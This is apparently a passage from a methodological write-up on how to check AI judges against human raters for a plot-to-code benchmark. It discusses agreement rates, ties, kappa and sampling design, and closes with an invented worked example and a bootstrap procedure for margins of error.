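Without ties, Claude-v1 looks as good as GPT-4, even though its verdict depended on the order in three-quarters of the nearly identical pairs. The both-orders rule turned those contradictions into ties, so dropping the ties removed them from the test and left only the cases easy enough for the judge to decide the same way twice. Claude-v1 kept 48% of its votes and GPT-4 kept 64%, so the share of votes left separates the two judges better than the 85% agreement rate does.

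In the table, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on about 886 of all 1,343 votes and about 730 of the 859 without ties. It therefore agreed with them on about 156 of the 484 votes that the second method dropped, or 32%. Two experts agreed with each other on about 27% of the votes dropped from their own comparison. People and judges can agree fairly well on which answer is better and still disagree about when two answers are equal.

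In the table, GPT-4 agrees with experts more often than they agree with each other, but this doesn't establish that it is a better judge than a human expert. A judge that always gives the most popular answer will score higher than the average person on this measure. For example, if three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of people agrees, while a judge that answers A agrees with two of the three people.

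Zheng and colleagues therefore compared individual votes with the majority vote on the same question. These matched 81% of the time with ties counted and 90% with ties excluded, which is roughly the best that any judge could do. GPT-4 agreed with experts 66% and 85% of the time, slightly more often than another expert did, but 15 points below that limit with ties and 5 points below it without.

### Recent image judges

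*VisionQ*, from October 2026, tests 21 current judges, but its headline accuracy measures agreement with the source papers' authors rather than with independent human raters. Those authors always named their own method or a variant of it as the winner. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched them on 68.6% of the 309 questions, Grok-4.20 came last with 39.8%, and random guessing would give 32.2%.

To check the authors' claims, Vu and colleagues had two people with a background in computer vision answer 126 of the questions without seeing method names or claims. Each saw the options in a different order and could answer "cannot tell / tie". One chose that answer on 0.8% of the questions and the other on 30.2%, although both had the same instructions. On the 88 questions where both picked an output, they picked the same one 70.5% of the time.

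The next table shows how often six judges agreed with the authors on these questions. It omits a separate column for the 19 questions on which a rater answered "cannot tell" and neither rater chose a different output from the one the authors chose.

| Judge | All 126 questions | Both raters chose the authors' winner (47) | A rater chose another output (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.4% | 80.9% | 60.0% |
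| GPT-5.3-codex | 61.9% | 78.7% | 48.3% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 59.5% | 70.2% | 51.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 54.8% | 74.5% | 36.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 50.0% | 63.8% | 38.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 46.8% | 53.2% | 38.3% |

The 47 questions in the middle column are the best test, because the authors and both raters agree on the answer. Even on those, the strongest judge got about one in five wrong. The last column is harder to interpret, because a judge that disagreed with the authors may have agreed with a rater.

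Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the authors' labels more often than either rater did (57.9% and 47.6%), but the raters could decline to choose. The judge may also have matched the labels by picking the more polished output instead of applying the criterion in the question. When Vu and colleagues removed the criterion and asked only which output was better overall, the six judges kept 86% to 97% of their accuracy.

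On the 205 questions with a reference image, adding the image and the full wording of the question raised the accuracy of the five larger judges by 4.9 to 9.8 points, but lowered that of the smallest, Gemma-4-E4B, by 8.8 points. The full wording alone made little difference. The larger judges' gains are encouraging for Plot2Code, which always shows the judge a reference.

*ReFigBench* (2026) has the task closest to Plot2Code's, asking models to rebuild scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides. The judge gave the higher score to the annotator's preferred figure in 72.4% of 2,990 annotations that named a winner. It matched individual annotations more often than two annotators matched each other, so much of the remaining disagreement may come from differences between people. The judge agreed with annotators about half the time when its two scores were less than two points apart, and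 87.0% of the time when they were more than ten points apart. The benchmark therefore counts gaps under two points as ties.

*ImagenWorld* (2026) compares a judge with people more fairly by holding both to the same standard. Three people rated each image, and the researchers compared each person's ratings with the average of the other two, then did the same with the judge. The judge came close to human consistency on most criteria, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.70, but fell short on visual flaws. It scored unreadable text and misaligned layouts too leniently, and these problems are also common in badly drawn plots.

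A high agreement rate can hide a larger gap. In *MDMR-Bench* (2026), judges went through checklists for images generated from several reference pictures. Gemini-3-Pro agreed with the majority of human raters on 85.3% of decisions. But a judge can score well on a checklist if most items have the same answer, so the benchmark also reports Cohen's kappa,

κ = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance),

where chance is the agreement expected if both sides kept their overall mix of answers but gave them at random. Kappa was 0.642, which implies that chance alone would give about 59%. People's agreement with each other was 0.88 on Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. The two measures aren't identical, but the difference suggests that this judge was still well short of human consistency.

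### How to run the check

*Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning in text-only language models, is a useful example of how to design this check. It had two people judge the same 350 pairs of images, with the left and right sides randomized separately for each person. To make sure close pairs were included, 240 of the pairs were chosen to cover four ranges of the gap between the judge's scores. The two people agreed on 70.6% of pairs, and nearly half of those agreements were ties.

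The judge agreed with people on 82.4% of the pairs where both people chose the same image and the judge's scores differed. Only 74 of the 350 pairs, about a fifth, met those conditions. When compared with one person at a time, the judge agreed 74.8% of the time.

For Plot2Code, a check could go like this:

1. **Sample pairs by closeness.** Sort the pairs by the gap between their single scores and draw some from each range. Then weight the results by how common each range is in the benchmark. If agreement is 55% on close pairs and 90% on the rest, and 70% of the benchmark's pairs are close, the overall rate is 65.5%. A sample with equal numbers of both would give 72.5%.
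2. **Use many pairs and a few people per pair.** Four people per pair is enough for most purposes, with two seeing each order. Nobody should see the same pair twice, because they might remember their first answer.
3. **Give people the judge's instructions and options,** including the same definition of a tie. MT-Bench told its experts to use the tie button "sparsely", while the judge's contradictions automatically became ties.
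4. **Hide the judge's verdict.** When an MT-Bench expert disagreed with GPT-4, the website showed GPT-4's explanation. The experts called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some may have noticed a real mistake, but others may have deferred to a fluent argument.
5. **Publish the full table of verdicts,** with the judge's wins, ties and losses against people's, and report how often people agree with each other.

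The choice of pairs can greatly affect how often the judge agrees with people. In a 2023 test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4V agreed with people on 95% of 100 pairs of captions but only 52.85% of 70 pairs of generated images. The researchers had changed a detail in one caption of each pair to make it wrong. Some of the image pairs took a human expert several minutes to decide.

Adding more pairs reduces the margin of error more than having more people judge each pair. Suppose 30% of the variation in whether an answer matches the judge comes from differences between pairs. With 920 answers and an agreement rate of 60%, the margin of error would be about 12 points for 20 pairs judged by 46 people each, but only 4 points for 230 pairs judged by 4 people each. Plot2Code's four model comparisons contain more than enough pairs for the second design. MT-Bench paid its experts $20 for judging 20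 questions, so 920 answers would cost $920 at the same rate.

### A worked example

In this invented example, the judge belongs to the same model family as X and compares X with Y on 100 pairs chosen at random. Four people judge each pair. A drawing wins if at least three of them choose it, and otherwise the pair is a tie.

| Judge's verdict | People: X wins | People: tie | People: Y wins | Total |
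|---|---|---|---|---|
| X wins | 28 | 9 | 5 | 42 |
| Tie | 11 | 15 | 12 | 38 |
| Y wins | 1 | 4 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 28 | 32 | 100 |

The judge and the people agree on 28 + 15 + 15 = 58 pairs, or 58%. Dropping every pair with a tie on either side leaves 49 pairs, of which they agree on 43, or 88%. The chance level for the full table comes from the totals:

0.42 × 0.40 + 0.38 × 0.28 + 0.20 × 0.32 = 0.338.

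Kappa is therefore (0.58 − 0.338) / (1 − 0.338) = 0.37, a modest level of agreement.

Each row shows how often people agree with one of the judge's verdicts. When the verdict is a win for X, people agree in 67% of cases, call a tie in 21% and prefer Y in 12%. When it is a win for Y, people agree in 75% of cases and prefer X in only 5%. The judge's ties are the least reliable, since people see a winner in 23 of the 38. Those winners are almost evenly split between X and Y, so the ties don't favour either model.

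The judge gives X a half-tie score of 61%, while people give it 54%. This 7-point gap in favour of the judge's own family looks like self-preference, but its margin of error is about 7.5 points, so it could be chance. With 400 pairs, the margin would be about half as large.

To compare the judge with a person, the experimenter needs each person's answers. Suppose the judge matches a single person's answer 54% of the time, and two people match each other 57% of the time. The judge is then nearly as good a stand-in for one person as another person would be. The 58% in the table isn't comparable with the 57%, because it measures the judge's agreement with the combined verdict of four people, which is less noisy than one person's answer.

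The margins of error should come from resampling pairs. A program draws 100 pairs with replacement, keeping the judge's verdict and all four human answers for each pair together, and recalculates every number. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. For the 58% agreement rate, the interval runs from about 48% to 68%. If the check covers several rivals on the same plots, the program should draw whole plots instead of individual pairs, as it would for a ranking.
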